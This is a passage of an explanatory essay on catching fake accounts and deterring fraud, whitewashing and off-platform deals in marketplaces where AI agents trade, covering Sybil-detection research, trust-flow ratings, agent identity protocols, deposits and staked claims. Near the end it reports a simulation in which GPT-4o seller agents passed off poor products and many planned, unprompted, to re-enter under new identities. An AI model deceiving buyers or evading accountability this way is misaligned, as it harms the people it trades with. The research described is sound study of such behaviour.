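A website can recognise a browser by its settings, fonts and screen size. Two accounts that always use the same browser probably belong to one person or household. But an agent that runs in its vendor's data centre uses the vendor's computers. If our freelancer and a thousand honest strangers use the same product, the marketplace sees more than a thousand accounts on nearly identical machines, and her five don't stand out.

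Internet addresses were weak evidence that accounts shared an operator even before 3ve used the addresses of infected home computers. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) noted that spammers took over unused blocks of addresses.

Fake accounts used to be easier to identify by their behaviour. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, compared 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. A limit of 40 friend requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fakes and none of the genuine users. On a freelance site, an honest agent could send 40 bids in an hour, so a similar limit would now catch honest agents as well as dishonest ones.

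Other people's reactions to an account are harder to fake. On the social network Renren, users accepted 79% of friend requests from genuine accounts but only 26% of those from fakes. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method that can detect new fake accounts on Facebook after only a few friend requests, partly from how the recipients respond. A marketplace could similarly check how often clients accept an account's bids, although an honest beginner may also have few bids accepted.

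Yang and colleagues also found Renren accounts that had no visible connection but promoted the same spam blogs, in similar words and at similar times. These similarities exposed the operator behind them. An agent can now write each account's messages in a different style without extra effort, and two honest freelancers whose agents run on the same model may send a client nearly identical bids within a minute of each other. A check for similar text is therefore more likely to miss cheats and flag honest users.

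Payments are easier to trace, but agents have complicated that as well. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The payments appear on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which wallet paid which but not who owns the wallets. Investigators of older cryptocurrency markets treated identical sums, regular timing and a shared source of funds as signs of fakery. Honest agents can show all three, since they may pay $0.001 for every request, run on a schedule, and use wallets that a company tops up for all its customers from one account.

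Ling and colleagues therefore check whether the money ever leaves the operator's control. In one cluster, a single source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the original source. A wallet company also funds many wallets from one account, but sellers have no reason to send it their revenue.

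Ling and colleagues found that 21.2% of 136.7 million payments over 280 days on Base, the blockchain they studied most closely, were provably fictitious. Another 63.8% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. They don't claim that each cluster has one owner, because some may be the internal accounts of a legitimate company. The remaining 15% were unexplained. A model they trained on human judgements flagged 88% of the payers behind these payments, but they warn that the judgements may reflect a stereotype of what fake traffic looks like. A marketplace that trained a detector this way could end up detecting agents rather than fake traffic.

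Timing can still help when the coincidence is extreme. Three wallets made some 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Honest agents can also stop together if their vendor's servers fail, but the self-payments are harder to explain.

### Friendships that fakes find hard to make

An operator can create any number of accounts and connect them to one another, but she needs other people's cooperation to connect them to honest users. SybilGuard, by Yu and colleagues, relies on this limit and models a social network as an honest region and a fake region joined by a small number of friendships, called attack edges. Each attack edge requires an honest user to trust the operator, so opening more accounts doesn't create more attack edges.

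SybilGuard is meant for networks with no central authority, where Douceur had shown that one operator can pose as many members. For each of her friends, a member chooses once, at random, which other friend she will forward that friend's messages to, so messages follow fixed routes through the network. She accepts a newcomer only if a route starting from the newcomer crosses one starting from herself within w steps.

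Routes between honest members usually cross. A route from a fake account must first pass through an attack edge, which is a link between a fake account and an honest member the operator has fooled. All routes that pass through the same attack edge in the same direction follow the same path from there. The honest member checking them can tell that they arrive together, and accepts at most w accounts from that direction. With g attack edges, that member accepts at most g × w fakes. For a network of a million people, w is about 2,000, so an operator who has fooled ten people can get up to about 20,000 fake accounts accepted, no matter how many more the operator creates.

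A company that runs a social network can use a simpler method because it can see every friendship. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for such companies in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The program starts by giving "trust" to some accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After fairly few rounds, the program stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result.

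The rounds must stop early, when little trust has crossed the few attack edges and most fakes therefore rank near the bottom. If the rounds continued for long enough, every account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends, and the ranking would be useless.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, and had people check samples of the lowest-ranked accounts. Nearly all of the bottom 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the bottom 200,000. Among higher-ranked accounts, the share dropped sharply to about 50% and then to 10%, because some fakes had made many real friends. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake, so the ranking made reviewers about 18 times as productive.

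Tuenti suited the method because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account had at least one friend, often another fake. On Renren, Yang and colleagues found that over 70% of fakes had no fake friends. Their operators had approached popular users, who accept strangers more readily, and each fake blended in separately among real users. *Íntegro* (2017) addresses this weakness by predicting which real users are likely to befriend fakes and giving their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti used it. If nearly every account at the very bottom of SybilRank's list was already fake, precision there couldn't have risen that much, so the gain must have come mainly from other parts of the ranking or from later data.

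A freelancer who uses false accounts to review her own work has to make them deal with one another, and those links can expose her. If she only uses them to place five bids on the same job, the accounts never need to interact, and a graph of interactions may show no connection between them.

### Bazaar

Marketplaces know which users have traded successfully with each other, though they usually don't know which users are friends. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) uses those trades to limit fraud. The system is unrelated to the Agent Bazaar simulation. The paper mentions an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

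Bazaar links two accounts after a successful sale and weights the link by the total value of their successful sales. Before a purchase, it calculates the max-flow score, which is how much trust can flow from buyer to seller. If the score is lower than the price, the marketplace flags the sale as risky.

Under an ordinary max-flow score, a freelancer with fifty accounts could use the same $200 of trust for each one. Bazaar prevents this by putting trust on hold while an order is open. If a shop places a $150 order with one of her accounts, only $50 of trust remains, so Bazaar flags a $100 order with another. Bazaar restores the $150 if the work arrives and removes it permanently if the shop reports fraud.

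Bazaar guarantees that a person can defraud others of no more than the value of her genuine trade with them, however many accounts she has. It therefore works without identifying which accounts belong together, and it can let an honest trader keep a separate account for each of her businesses.

Fraud can still be profitable under the limit. A seller with $10,000 of honest sales has earned her normal profit on them and can then steal up to $10,000. Bazaar also has little data for assessing an honest newcomer's first sale.

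Post and colleagues tested their system on more than 8 million auctions, covering 90 days of trade in five popular categories on eBay's British site. They say it would rarely have affected honest users and would have flagged £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback. Some of that feedback may have been about lost parcels rather than fraud.

### How Anduin rates a provider

Agents have made payment records larger and easier to obtain. *Anduin*, released in November 2026, uses 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. Over 157 days, 162,882 buyers made these payments to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains, and the median payment was one cent. *Anduin* is meant to help an agent choose, without written reviews, identity checks or deposits, a provider it has never used.

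Anduin draws a graph with buyers on one side, providers on the other, and a link wherever a buyer has paid a provider. In the simplest version, the weight of each link is the dollars paid. Anduin starts from one buyer and finds the providers she has paid, then the other buyers who paid them, then the providers those buyers have paid but she hasn't. This resembles a shop's "customers who bought this also bought" feature, except that it considers the amount of money paid as well as the number of customers.

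In the paper's example, the buyer has paid $4 to a known provider. One other customer has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin can rate the new provider in three ways.

The max-flow rating is 4 because all the flow has to start with the buyer's own $4, even though the two other customers could carry $9 between them. Every sufficiently popular provider reaches this limit, so ties are often the result. They affected 78% of the buyers in Anduin's tests.

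The summed rating is 5, with the buyer's $4 available to each customer separately. The larger customer contributes 4, because the buyer's payment still limits him, and the smaller one contributes 1.

The amplified rating is 8. Two customers connect the known provider to the new one, so Anduin doubles the buyer's $4 to $8 and lets the two customers share it. The smaller customer can use only $1 of his half, and the larger one can use the rest of it. Large customers therefore count for more than they do under the summed rating.

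Now suppose the new provider is a fraud, and its owner also controls all the customers who have paid it. She can record payments from her fake customers to her provider for almost nothing, because the money stays with her. But to connect those customers to an honest buyer, she must also have them pay a provider that the buyer already uses, and that money goes to somebody else.

Every route from the buyer to the fraudulent provider has to cross one of the operator's payments to the buyer's known providers. These payments form a cut, a set of links whose removal would leave no route. The flow can't exceed the total weight of a cut, so if the operator has spent $50 with those known providers, her rating is at most 50, however many accounts she splits the money between. Anduin proves the same limit for all three ratings.

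Only the max-flow rating is also limited by what the buyer herself has paid to her known providers. The summed and amplified ratings can rise above that amount as more customers join in.

### What it costs to buy first place

Anduin tested its ratings by checking whether the provider it ranked first was the next new one that the buyer paid. This was possible for only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in its 90-day sample. The rest made no payments in the following 30 days, or didn't start by trying a new provider that at least two buyers had already used. A buyer had about 380 providers to choose from on average, so a random guess would rarely have been right.

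Researchers compared the ratings with collaborative filtering, which counts how many of the buyer's fellow customers have paid the new provider. They then calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to rank a fraudulent provider first, or in the top 25, for these buyers.

| Rating | First choice correct | First place, all 813 buyers | First place, largest buyer | Top 25, all 813 buyers |
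|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 | $50 |
| Max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, but manipulating it for all 813 buyers costs 23 times as much. Collaborative filtering is cheap to manipulate because a fake customer who pays two providers one cent each counts as much as a real one.

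The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the sample. But spending was very uneven, and the deterrent was much weaker for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. An attacker could take first place with that buyer for $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending. If this brought in even 5% of that spending over the next 90 days, the attacker would receive about $630. An agent that buys a cent's worth at a time might notice bad service before spending that much, but an attacker who sold something mediocre could still profit.

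The attacker may not lose the full $291 either. Anduin counts money paid to honest providers as lost, but the attacker gets services in return. An operator who needed the data or computing power anyway would get her rating at no extra cost.

### Where Anduin's limit fails

The proof depends on two assumptions. Anduin states one explicitly, that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. This assumption may be easy to break because the median payment is one cent. The attacker could sell something cheap and useful, such as currency conversions, and wait for customers.

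Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a provider the attacker owns. The attacker opens 100 fake customer accounts, and each pays $4 to that provider and $4 to a fraudulent one. All this money returns to the attacker, so she pays only fees. The fraudulent provider's max-flow rating is still 4, because the buyer's own $4 payment limits it, but its summed and amplified ratings are both 400. The summed and amplified versions of Anduin, which predict well, therefore break down when one operator runs many accounts.

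The other assumption, which appears only in the proof, is that no honest customer has ever paid the fraudulent provider. But many frauds begin with honest trade. Post and colleagues saw this on eBay, where some sellers built up good records and then took payment for goods they never sent. In Anduin's example, one honest customer who has paid each provider $8 is enough to give the new provider a rating of 4, even if its owner has spent nothing.

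She can then use that customer by adding one fake customer who pays each provider a cent. Two customers now connect the providers, so the amplified rating doubles the buyer's $4. The honest customer can carry the extra amount, and the rating rises from 4 to 8 for about a cent plus fees.

Anduin also can't distinguish a satisfied customer from a cheated one, because it uses only payment data. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in its data dealt with each other just once. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed, but their payments still count in the provider's favour.

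Network fees are another weak point. The costs in the table come from a version that adds $0.017 to the weight of every payment for the network's fee, assuming the attacker pays it. But according to Ling and colleagues, the companies that process x402 payments cover this fee for their users. If one of the buyer's known providers charges $0.001 per request, an attacker could then make 1,000 requests for $1 and gain a weight of 18. Counting only the price paid would prevent this but slightly reduce accuracy.

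Some of the trade may not be real. Anduin removes wallets' payments to themselves, but not payments within the linked clusters that Ling and colleagues found. The two studies' periods overlap by three months. Some of the 813 "buyers" could be wallets controlled by an operator who is paying their own accounts. The next provider those wallets pay would be easy to predict, but of no interest to anyone else.

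Four researchers wrote Anduin at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used for most x402 payments. Circle would benefit if agents could judge one another by their USDC payments alone. Anyone can check the proof, so this interest doesn't make it less reliable, but it is a good reason for someone outside Circle to repeat the tests with the suspicious clusters removed.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) stays closer to Bazaar. Its protocol puts trust on hold during each payment between agents and destroys it if the buyer complains, so a cheated customer no longer counts as a recommendation. But complaints also let an attacker use up the trust that honest agents place in one another, by paying honest agents and then complaining. *AgentValve* limits this by keeping routes short. If a route has at most four links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $3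 of that trust.

In tests, honest agents' possible losses stayed within a fixed limit even against 10,000 fake identities. But approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for a one-cent purchase. The system also needs some agents that everyone trusts from the start.

### The rating that costs $0.0027 to change

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of AI agents and reviews of them, which has been running on blockchains since January 2026. An agent's score there is the mean of its reviews. On Base, the median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 was $0.0027, the fee for posting one review. It was $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. *Anduin* cites the Base figure to show that ordinary ratings are easy to manipulate, but describes it slightly inaccurately as the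 cost of shifting a "median reputation", when the median is of the costs.

A median score would be harder to shift than a mean. If an agent has four reviews averaging 88, one more review of 100 would raise its mean to 90.4. With 40 reviews averaging 88, it would need eight more reviews of 100 to reach 90, at a total cost of about two cents on Base. The register also accepts scores outside the range of 0 to 100. Its most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with a mean of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero. The size of one extreme score doesn't affect a median, though an operator with enough accounts could still outvote the honest reviewers.

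ERC-8004 forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can avoid this rule by using another wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing the source of each reviewer's first funds. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers shared a funding source with other reviewers, compared with 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain. Removing every review by these reviewers would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no reviews.

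These percentages are better read as shares of suspected fakes than of proven ones, because a wallet company's honest customers can also share a source of funds. A separate check supports the suspicion on Base, where only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a USDC payment of the type x402 uses, so most of the others had probably not bought anything through it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. Even with a payment required, an owner could use a second wallet to buy from her own agent, just as our freelancer could hire herself for trivial jobs.

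### Why a good detector accuses so many honest people

Suppose a marketplace has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest ones, so 51% of the 19,400 flagged accounts are honest.

If the marketplace wants 95% of its accusations to be right, it can make only about 500 false ones, or one for every 2,000 honest accounts. Showing that a detector's false positive rate is that low takes a large test. Renren's limit on friend requests flagged none of 1,000 genuine accounts, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 false positives in this marketplace.

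Agents could make these numbers worse. If honest agents resemble one another so closely that the detector flags 3% of honest accounts instead of 1%, it will produce 29,700 false positives, and about three-quarters of the flagged accounts will be honest.

A second test can greatly reduce the share of false accusations. If it catches 90% of the fakes flagged by the first test and wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts, 8,550 fakes and 495 honest accounts fail both, and almost 95% of the accusations are right. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. Two sisters who share a laptop probably share an internet connection as well, so checking both adds little. The same is true of honest agents from the same vendor, which share servers and a writing style.

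Cao and colleagues concluded from Tuenti's experience that a program should rank suspicious accounts and people should decide which to suspend. Tuenti's staff could review 250 to 350 reported accounts an hour, so reviewing all 19,400 would take them under 80 hours. That rate allows only 10 to 14 seconds per account, which may be enough to spot an obvious spammer but not to work out whether two freelancers are sisters. Spending ten minutes on each account would take one person about 400 working days.

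### Wrongful bans and what appeals can repair

In March 2026 Meta said it would rely more on AI to decide which Facebook and Instagram accounts break its rules, and to handle appeals. That month it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), she appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

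Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff did and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools issued the five bans the New York Times had asked about. The 13% doesn't measure how many honest people lose their accounts. If staff would have made the 9,900 mistakes in the example above, the new tools would still make about 8,600.

An account can also break the rules while its owner is innocent. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group called JuneteenthNY, Meta deleted them over alleged child-abuse material. She sent identity documents and complained to the FTC, but The Next Web reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Linking accounts to a single operator carries the same risk, because ten accounts taken over by one thief look as if they had always belonged to one person.

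Appeals work best when they bring in evidence that the detector didn't have. If a similar program examines the same data again, it will probably repeat the mistake. The sisters could each show an identity document, and an agent's owner could show its logs, but only if they know what the platform suspects. The Amsterdam court that ruled for Uber's drivers recognised this when it gave them a right to know the grounds for their dismissal. But a real cheat could use a full explanation to learn which traces to hide. A platform could compromise by telling the sisters that it believes one person runs both accounts, but not that the laptop prompted the suspicion.

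Even a good appeals process leaves many mistakes. If all 9,900 honest owners appeal and reviewers decide 90% of the cases correctly, 990 of them still lose their accounts. The operators of the fakes can also appeal, and agents let them do it with little effort. If they appeal for all 9,500 fake accounts, 950 come back. Some honest owners won't appeal, perhaps because they rarely use the account or don't want to send a stranger their passport.

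A freelancer who wins an appeal also can't recover the time she lost. If she normally earns $200 a day, she loses $1,400 during a week's wait, and her client may have hired somebody else. When the only evidence is that two accounts look alike, a platform can choose a milder step that is easy to undo. It could stop counting the reviews the accounts give each other, or tell clients that bids from the two accounts may come from the same person, and leave both accounts open while it checks.

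## Deterring evasion with verified identity, deposits and penalties

A platform can deter evasion without catching everyone. Breaking a rule doesn't pay if

G < p × L + c

where G is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that the platform finds out, L is what the evader then loses, and c is the cost she bears even if nobody finds out.

On the $1,000 checkout job, G is the $100 fee and c is $65 ($60 of lost protection and $5 for arranging the deal), so the shop and the freelancer come out $35 ahead by leaving the platform. If there is a 2% chance that the platform notices and closes an account worth $2,000 to its owner, the expected cost rises by $40 to $105, and they stay. A 1.5% chance would raise it to only $95, so they would still leave.

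In the whitewashing example, the platform always catches the freelancer, so p is 1. She makes $200 by cheating a client, and starting again under a new name costs her $85. If she also forfeits a $150 deposit, her total cost rises to $235 and the fraud no longer pays. But if copies of her agent can rebuild her reviews and cut the cost of starting again to $25, her total cost is only $175 and the fraud pays again. To deter her, the deposit would then have to exceed $175, which is her $200 gain minus the $25 cost of starting again.

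False positives weaken deterrence as well as harming honest people. Suppose the platform closes an account after 2% of the jobs taken off the platform, but also after 1% of the jobs that stay. Staying then carries an expected loss of $20 per job, so the threat makes leaving only $20 more costly than staying, and the pair in this example leaves. To keep them, the platform would have to threaten a loss of more than $3,500, and every honest pair's expected loss would rise to more than $35 per job.

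L is also limited. An operator loses little when the platform closes a spare account, and a fine can't recover more money than the operator has. Three ticket brokers, for example, paid only $3.7 million of the $31 million they owed. Verified identity makes it harder for an operator to abandon a bad record, and a deposit lets the platform take a penalty from money it already holds.

### Signed web requests

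To hold someone responsible for an agent's message, a marketplace has to trace the message to a piece of software, then to the customer using it, and finally to a real person or firm. Each existing standard covers only part of this process.

Web Bot Auth lets a marketplace verify which vendor's agent sent a request. The vendor creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. Its agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address, so the marketplace can fetch the public key and check the signature. An impostor that copies the agent's user-agent string still can't produce the signature without the private key.

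According to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, such a signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature could have shown Amazon that a request came through Perplexity's Comet, but not which shopper had sent it or whether one person ran several accounts.

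A vendor with a bad record can also abandon its address and publish keys at a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest software that wants sites to recognise it. Signing is also voluntary. In ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, Frank Teruel warns that dishonest agents will probably use the same pages as ordinary customers, so relying on agents to identify themselves leaves a large gap. Teruel is an executive at Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, but the protocol's limits support his warning.

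Web Bot Auth was still a draft in September 2026. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites and employs Meunier, is working with Mastercard and American Express on using Web Bot Auth for purchases by agents, according to Digital Transactions.

### Proof that the customer agreed to pay

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, can identify the customer as well as the agent. Visa vets an agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks each signature against the agent's public key. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature is valid only for one shop's website and one kind of action, either browsing or paying. If the customer agrees, the request can also identify her and her card. The shop learns that Visa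 has approved the agent and that the agent claims to have a particular customer's permission.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records a user's permission for an agent's purchase in signed statements called mandates. A shop owner who won't be present for the purchase can sign an intent mandate that, for example, lets her agent spend up to $1,000 on a new checkout page by Friday. If she is present, she can sign a cart mandate that fixes the seller and the price. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. Both the seller and a bank settling a later dispute can check what the owner approved.

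None of this proves that a marketplace allows the payment. If the owner has authorised her agent to pay the freelancer $950, her signature is as valid off the platform as on it. Mandates could encourage off-platform deals by giving both sides better evidence if something goes wrong. They also do little against false identities, since one person can hold several cards. Key Investment Group allegedly used thousands of card numbers.

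Mandates could still help establish whether the owner or the agent intended an evasion. If the owner's mandate allowed payment only through the platform and the agent paid elsewhere, the record clears her and points to the agent. A mandate without that limit is less informative, because the owner may have forgotten the limit or left it out on purpose.

The card companies have built more than shoppers have used so far. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). By November, more than 40 European banks and 85 other companies had joined Visa's test programme, where they are testing, among other things, how to recognise a trustworthy agent, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer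 und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). But agents still made few purchases, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation, but that was in early 2026.

### Naming the agent and the person behind it

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent its own ID, which could carry information such as its certifications and past incidents. A marketplace could then tell the freelancer's agent from a stranger's copy of the same product. The ID doesn't by itself show who is responsible for the agent, so Chan and colleagues treat linking the ID to a person or company as a separate step. They also discuss rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A marketplace could use a rollback to cancel a forbidden deal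 before any money moves, which is much gentler than closing an account.

Early versions of agent IDs exist. Walmart's Agent Profiles name each agent within a customer's account, but they work only at Walmart. The ERC-8004 registries work across many services, but an owner can register more agents from another wallet.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect an agent to its user. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons. The user logs in through a company where she already has an account, and the company issues a token confirming that the account is hers. A second token describes the agent. She then authorises a delegation token that refers to both tokens and states what the agent may do, such as posting jobs and paying through escrow. The marketplace checks all three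 before it accepts an order.

An agent token proves that the holder of a certain login gave the agent certain powers, but not that she has only one login. Someone with ten email accounts could authorise ten agents under ten names. OAuth is already widely used, but the agent tokens are an addition that marketplaces would have to adopt. Amazon's clause on agents, for example, relies on a truthful user-agent string instead.

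*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of one person opening multiple accounts. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, and puts one on her phone. When she joins a marketplace, the phone proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that marketplace but is different everywhere else. If she tries to open a second account, the marketplace sees the same pseudonym. Neither the marketplace nor the issuer can use it to follow her to other sites, even if they share data.

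This credential is close to the one-per-market certificate that Friedman and Resnick wanted, and Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use it to vouch for their AI assistants. The marketplace learns that a real person is behind an account, but not her name, whether she is honest or whether she is the one using it. A marketplace that accepts credentials from three issuers may also let some people open three accounts.

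Systems of this kind exist, but few marketplaces depend on them. World, a project that scans people's irises to check that they haven't registered before, had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country. The European Union requires its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These could make proof of identity much more common, but a wallet doesn't automatically limit anyone to one account per marketplace.

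### Rented credentials, privacy and exclusion

All these systems can verify a credential that its owner has rented out. If the freelancer can rent a stranger's personhood credential for $20, starting again under a new name costs her $105 instead of $85, and she still makes $200 from each fraud.

It is better to penalize the person who lends the credential. If access to a freelance site is worth $10 to her and lending carries a 50% chance of a ban, she expects to lose $5 and will take the $20. If the ban also covered delivery apps and ticket sites, and access to all of them was worth $500 to her, she would expect to lose $250 and would probably refuse. But a wrongful ban would then cost an honest person $500. The companies would also need a shared identifier to enforce the wider ban, so deterring renting this way would weaken the privacy that separate pseudonyms are meant to protect.

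Repeated face or fingerprint checks work without the shared identifier, but a willing lender can pass them, as Uber's selfie checks showed. The checks raise the price of renting an account because the lender has to stay available. The higher price may deter someone who wants an account for one $200 fraud, but not someone who expects to earn thousands from it.

A proposal published by AI Frontiers tries to preserve privacy by matching the identity check to the risk. A trader could ignore an agent's identity for a small purchase, confirm only that an identifier exists for a larger one, or ask for specific details. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data, including the principal's identity, and release it only through legal process if the agent had caused harm. This seems well suited to serious fraud but less so to small evasions, because a platform is unlikely to go to court to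 identify someone over a lost $100 fee.

Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents but can't pass an automated face check, or can't afford the phone that holds the credential. People who build their own agents may have trouble too, since Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way to recognise "Visa-approved" agents. If shops rejected all other agents, a card company would decide which software could buy things.

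### Deposits and staked claims

A deposit can deter evasion without revealing who the user is. It also costs honest beginners less than having their early earnings kept low, which a marketplace would otherwise need to do to deter whitewashing. If money costs our freelancer 10% a year, a $150 deposit costs her $15 a year, while the reduced earnings in the earlier example cost each beginner $195. But a freelancer without $150 can't join. An insurer could post the deposit for her, and might ask to inspect her agent's logs before setting the premium.

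A platform that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find people guilty. It would be better to pay the money to the victims or a charity, and to let someone outside the platform hear appeals. Wrongful forfeitures are easier to repair than wrongful bans, because the platform can refund a $150 deposit in full but can't restore the clients someone lost during a month off the platform.

A staked claim is a deposit behind one statement, such as "this laptop is new". *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper, calculates how large it should be. A cheat sells a poor product as a good one for a price s, after spending k to make it. She loses the stake w with probability p, so cheating loses money if

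w > (s − k) / p

If a seller charges $100 for an item that cost her $20 and buyers always challenge false claims, the stake must exceed $80. If only half of buyers challenge them, it must exceed $160.

The working paper tested stakes on 250 people in the United States, who played buyers in a market of seven automated sellers for up to seven rounds. Half used an ordinary market with ratings, and half used one where sellers could also back their claims with a stake. Good products cost 6 points to make and were worth 14 to a buyer, while poor ones cost 2 and were worth 6. Sellers advertised everything as good and charged 10 points, or 12 with a stake. A cheated buyer could pay a small fee to challenge a staked claim and collect the stake of 8 points. An automatic judge decided every challenge correctly.

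By the paper's own formula, the stake should have exceeded 10 points. It was smaller, so a cheat who lost it still made a profit of 2 points, though this was less than the 6 points an honest seller made with a stake. But a cheat who staked nothing made 8 points on each sale, more than any honest seller. The scheme could therefore deter cheating only if buyers avoided products without a stake.

To some extent they did. The paper's regression implies that, at equal ratings, staked products in the market with stakes sold about 0.49 units per round and unstaked ones about 0.19, compared with 0.37 for products in the ordinary market. Staked products also made their first sale more than three rounds earlier than unstaked ones. The paper's conclusion that a stake is worth nearly twice as much as reputation depends on the unit used for ratings, because it compares having a stake with a one-unit change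 in a seller's rating.

Total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with stakes, and buyers were worse off. They had the same budget as in the ordinary market, but staked products cost 20% more. Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake, and lost the fee. The paper reports fewer false claims in that market, but the drop had not yet been tested for statistical significance. The experiment provides good evidence that buyers value stakes but little evidence that stakes make sellers honest, because the sellers followed fixed scripts.

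Two later papers tested sellers that could adapt. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) also recruited 250 people for *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* and found that stakes limited deception by AI sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* used GPT-4o agents as both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. A seller could make $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one, but lost an $8 stake if a buyer challenged the claim. Letting sellers back their claims with a stake cut counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Each average comes from only five runs.

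The same simulation provides some of the best evidence on whitewashing by agents. In the market without stakes, 63.4% of sellers questioned before they acted showed an intention to return under a new identity, although nobody had told them to. This percentage measures plans, but the paper mentions that some sellers did re-enter. Stakes help against this because they are attached to a claim rather than a name, so a seller who changes names still loses the money.

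The researchers also planted messages among the sellers about debts, a price war or higher platform fees. With stakes, false sales fell to zero under the fee messages and to 1.0 per run under the debt messages. Stakes barely helped in the price war, with 8.0 false sales per run compared with 9.8 without them. The fee result is weak evidence about off-platform deals, because these sellers had no way to take a buyer elsewhere.

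Stakes work best when the victim notices the lie and wants to report it. In an off-platform deal, both sides gain, so neither has a reason to complain. A platform could give clients a reason by offering them part of the freelancer's deposit if they report her. Our freelancer would then have to worry that any client who suggested paying elsewhere was setting a trap. But some clients' agents would start suggesting it only to collect the reward.

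### Making it worthwhile to stay

A platform can also deter evasion without detecting it, by charging less for repeat business or by insuring only the jobs that clients pay for on the platform. Airbnb, for instance, covers hosts for damage by guests who booked through the site. Suppose a guarantee is worth $40 to the shop and the freelancer and costs the platform $15 to provide. It deters them as much as the 2% chance of losing a $2,000 account, and the platform still keeps $85 of its fee. A guarantee also carries no risk of wrongly closing an honest user's account.

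An agent that considers only the price would ignore the guarantee. The platform could show agents what the guarantee is worth by giving them a total that includes the expected cost of a failed job. However, the agent would have to trust a figure from a company that wants its owner to stay. Independent insurers could provide a more believable figure through the premiums they would charge to cover the same risk.

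### Agents that don't respond to penalties

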